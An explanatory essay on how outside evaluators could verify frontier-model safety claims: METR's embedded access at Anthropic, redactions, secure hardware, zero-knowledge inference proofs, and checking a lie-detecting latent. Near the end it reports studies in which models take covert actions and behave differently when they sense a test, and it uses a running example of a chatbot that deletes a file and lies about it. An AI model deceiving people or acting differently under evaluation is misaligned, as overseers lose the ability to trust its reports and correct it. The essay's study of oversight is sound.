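Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to embed outside evaluators. The first evaluator Anthropic named was Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which Anthropic published on 15 October, says the company has started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office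 space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams.

It is unclear whether METR's employee-level access to Anthropic's models covers model internals, because CNA's report doesn't mention weights or activations. If Anthropic's risk assessors can run SAEs on its models, METR's staff may be able to do so too, but that is an inference. CNA reports that model architecture remains off limits, along with customer data and legally privileged information. An earlier version of the story, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, instead lists certain architecture details among the things Anthropic can redact from METR's publications. The difference matters because a reviewer must know which layer and site a dictionary reads to test it properly, but doesn't need to publish those details.

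Anthropic plans three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier, which includes the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact some of what they publish, but they can publicly challenge the redactions. METR is in the highest tier, which has similar publication rights and gives evaluators access like an employee's.

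OpenAI's arrangements are less settled. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of an October CNBC report, quotes the company as "actively finalizing contracts" with safety assessors. It also reports that OpenAI had just fired three employees over their handling of sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputes this. If employees are afraid to talk to evaluators, an embedded reviewer may never hear about the four dictionaries the company didn't publish.

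In November, METR published its first assessment under the new access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR disclosed that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and describe the redactions in general terms. Readers still have to trust METR's judgment, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

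An embedded review of latent 8,041 should need fewer redactions. A sentence such as "the latent fired on 24 of 100 lies" wouldn't help a competitor build a better model, so a developer would struggle to justify removing it. The lies might come from confidential conversations, but the reviewer could write new examples for publication.

### Fingerprints and secure hardware

A remote reviewer could trust the developer's numbers more if the developer had to show which model produced them. The developer would first publish a fingerprint of the weights, a short string computed from them that changes if any weight changes. A well-designed fingerprint doesn't reveal the weights. The developer would then have to show that a score came from the weights with that fingerprint.

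Secure hardware lets reviewers verify measurements without seeing the weights. A suitable chip loads the weights into memory that the rest of the machine can't read, computes their fingerprint and runs a measurement program that the reviewer has inspected. It then signs the result with a key the manufacturer built into it, and the reviewer checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. The model runs at close to normal speed because the chip only has to sign the result.

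The reviewer has to trust the chip maker and the chip's resistance to tampering. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out that the protection on Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, doesn't cover sophisticated physical attacks. This is a bigger problem in an audit than in ordinary cloud computing, because the developer being audited usually owns the machine. Using a neutral data centre could reduce the risk, but the developer would then have to send its weights there, at least in encrypted form.

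### Proofs and what they cost

A zero-knowledge proof lets reviewers rely on mathematics instead of trusting the chip. The developer runs the model and produces a file showing that weights with the published fingerprint turn a given input into a given output. Anyone can check the file without seeing the weights.

In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, an open-source prototype that proves which model generated a reply. The researchers tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with about 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), FlashProve processes about 110 tokens per second on one H100. Each model's fingerprint takes about 39 minutes to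 prepare and covers roughly 16 million requests. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and one processor thread can check it in 21 seconds.

The proofs take about 72 times as much GPU time as running the same model normally, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested. That would be a heavy burden for a public chat service but manageable for an audit. A safety test of 300 conversations with 1,024 tokens each would take one H100 about 47 minutes. The proofs would fill 5.6 gigabytes, and a reviewer could check them in under two hours on a single thread.

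| System | Model | Reported speed | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 110 tokens per second on one H100 | Handles at most 1,024 tokens |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick | 1,000 tokens in 14.3 hours | The figure comes from Anthropic, which built FlashProve |
| Attestable | A different model | 53 to 77 tokens per second | The company hasn't published its code |
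| A 2025 preprint that noze cites | Llama 3 8B | 150 seconds per token on one processor core | The preprint doesn't describe the test set-up |

Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) gives the VerInf and Attestable speeds and lists FlashProve's limits. FlashProve handles only mixture-of-experts models. A model that used all 400 billion parameters on every token would need more than 20 times as many calculations. FlashProve also reveals the model's architecture, which, according to CNA's later report, Anthropic keeps even from METR. The time taken to generate a proof might leak information about the weights, a risk Anthropic left for later work.

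A proof limited to 1,024 tokens can't cover the running example, in which a chatbot deletes a file and lies about it 2,000 tokens later. Attestable reports its own limit as 16,000 tokens, which would be enough for that conversation but not for a long agent session.

FlashProve also proves the output of a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, while companies normally run models with floating-point numbers. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from ordinary floating-point runs matched the whole-number model's top choice at every position. Small differences like these could also push a latent above or below its threshold, so a proof that latent 8,041 was inactive in the whole-number version wouldn't fully settle whether it was inactive in the deployed one.

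No one has yet shown that FlashProve can prove a latent's strength, but the extra calculation could be small. For a JumpReLU latent, the developer would have to prove the activation at one layer and then multiply it by one encoder row, which takes 5,376 multiplications per token. A TopK latent is harder because its activity depends on all the others, so the proof would need the whole encoder. With 2.1 million latents, the encoder has about 11 billion weights, compared with the 17 billion parameters that Llama 4 Maverick uses per token. Proving an FVU would need the whole encoder for either type.

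### A proven score for latent 8,041

If someone builds this extension, a developer could prove that latent 8,041 never activated in the safety test. As long as the proof refers to the published dictionary file, the developer could not invent the zero activations or raise the latent's threshold for the test. The developer also could not present one model's result as another's, provided the public service proves its replies against the same fingerprint. Anthropic has announced no plan to do this for its commercial Claude services.

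The proof can also cover the list of conversations. If the developer publishes a fingerprint of the list before the test, it can't drop the 12 conversations in which the latent fired without being detected. However, the developer could have tried 1,000 conversations privately beforehand and listed only those with favorable results.

The proof shows that the latent stayed inactive, but not that it detects lies. The developer could also prove that a latent for baking recipes stayed inactive. With the invented hit rate of 24%, latent 8,041's inactivity would be weak evidence even if the proof were flawless. Likewise, a proven FVU of 0.2 wouldn't show whether the dictionary's latents match anything the model uses.

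Proofs would be more useful for conversations that the reviewer picks. If the reviewer sends 100 new lies and the developer returns proven feature strengths for them, the developer can't fake the hit rate, though it could still refuse some of the texts. The reviewer can then use the hit rate to judge how much evidence the feature's silence in the safety test provides, and the developer never reveals its weights or activations.

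### Developers' objections and the replies

Developers worry most about losing the weights. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) gives a safety reason for this worry as well as a commercial one. Evaluators who can fine-tune a model or use a version without safety training can find dangers that an ordinary attacker couldn't reach, which gives the developer a margin of safety. But if the weights leak, attackers can do the same and the margin disappears.

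This is a strong argument against sending copies of the weights to many reviewers, but a weaker one against returning latent strengths or activations, because the weights then stay on the developer's servers. Embedded evaluators could do more harm, and The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that companies fear these evaluators might take secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion include having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. Evaluators already have some safeguards of their own. For example, METR (2026) sorts information into six confidentiality levels and limits who can see the most sensitive material. An exclusivity rule would leave labs with fewer evaluators to choose from, and only a handful of groups do this work.

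A competitor could also use activations to train a copy of the model. With a vocabulary of 262,000 entries, each token of a reply carries about 18 bits, while a raw activation with 5,376 entries takes up about 86,000 bits. Most of those bits may be useless for copying, but they could still give a competitor far more to train on than the text alone. The developer could reduce this risk by limiting how much data a reviewer can collect. A reviewer needs perhaps a million tokens to check an FVU, while a competitor might want billions, and the reviewer can often work with averages that the developer's server computes.

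Cost is the least convincing objection for a single review, because running a few million tokens through a model costs a large developer almost nothing. Building a secure system that outsiders can use is the expensive part, but some of the groundwork exists. *NNsight and NDIF* notes that Anthropic has an internal system called Garçon for remotely inspecting and modifying large models. Garçon gives each user a separate copy of the model because sharing one would be unsafe, so opening it to dozens of reviewers would take a lot of hardware.

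Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that developers should accept these drawbacks because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo removed the passages of o3's written reasoning in which the model considered that it might be in a test. The model's rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Some of this awareness also doesn't appear in written reasoning. In Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's probes and other tools for reading activations found signs of unspoken test awareness 6.5% of the time, while the model mentioned it only 0.8% of the time.

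These results support access to activations more than they support sparse dictionaries, since Anthropic found the unspoken awareness with probes and a tool that describes activations in words. Apollo Research evaluates models for AI companies, so it would benefit from the access it recommends. It acknowledges that researchers still have to work out the secure infrastructure, and it concedes elsewhere that a deep inspection of how a company trains its models would involve some of the most sensitive intellectual property in the world.

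For now, developers mostly decide how much access to give reviewers. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), an expert named Chan says evaluators have to stay on the companies' "good side" because access is voluntary, and blames this for short testing periods and limited API access. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further on paper. According to Apollo, it defines adequate access for a company's own evaluators to include activations where appropriate.

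Apollo wants outside evaluators to have the same kinds of access as a company's internal evaluators, unless the company can show that an alternative works equally well. Under that rule, a developer that cites latent 8,041 in a safety report would have to let outside evaluators run that latent on conversations they choose.
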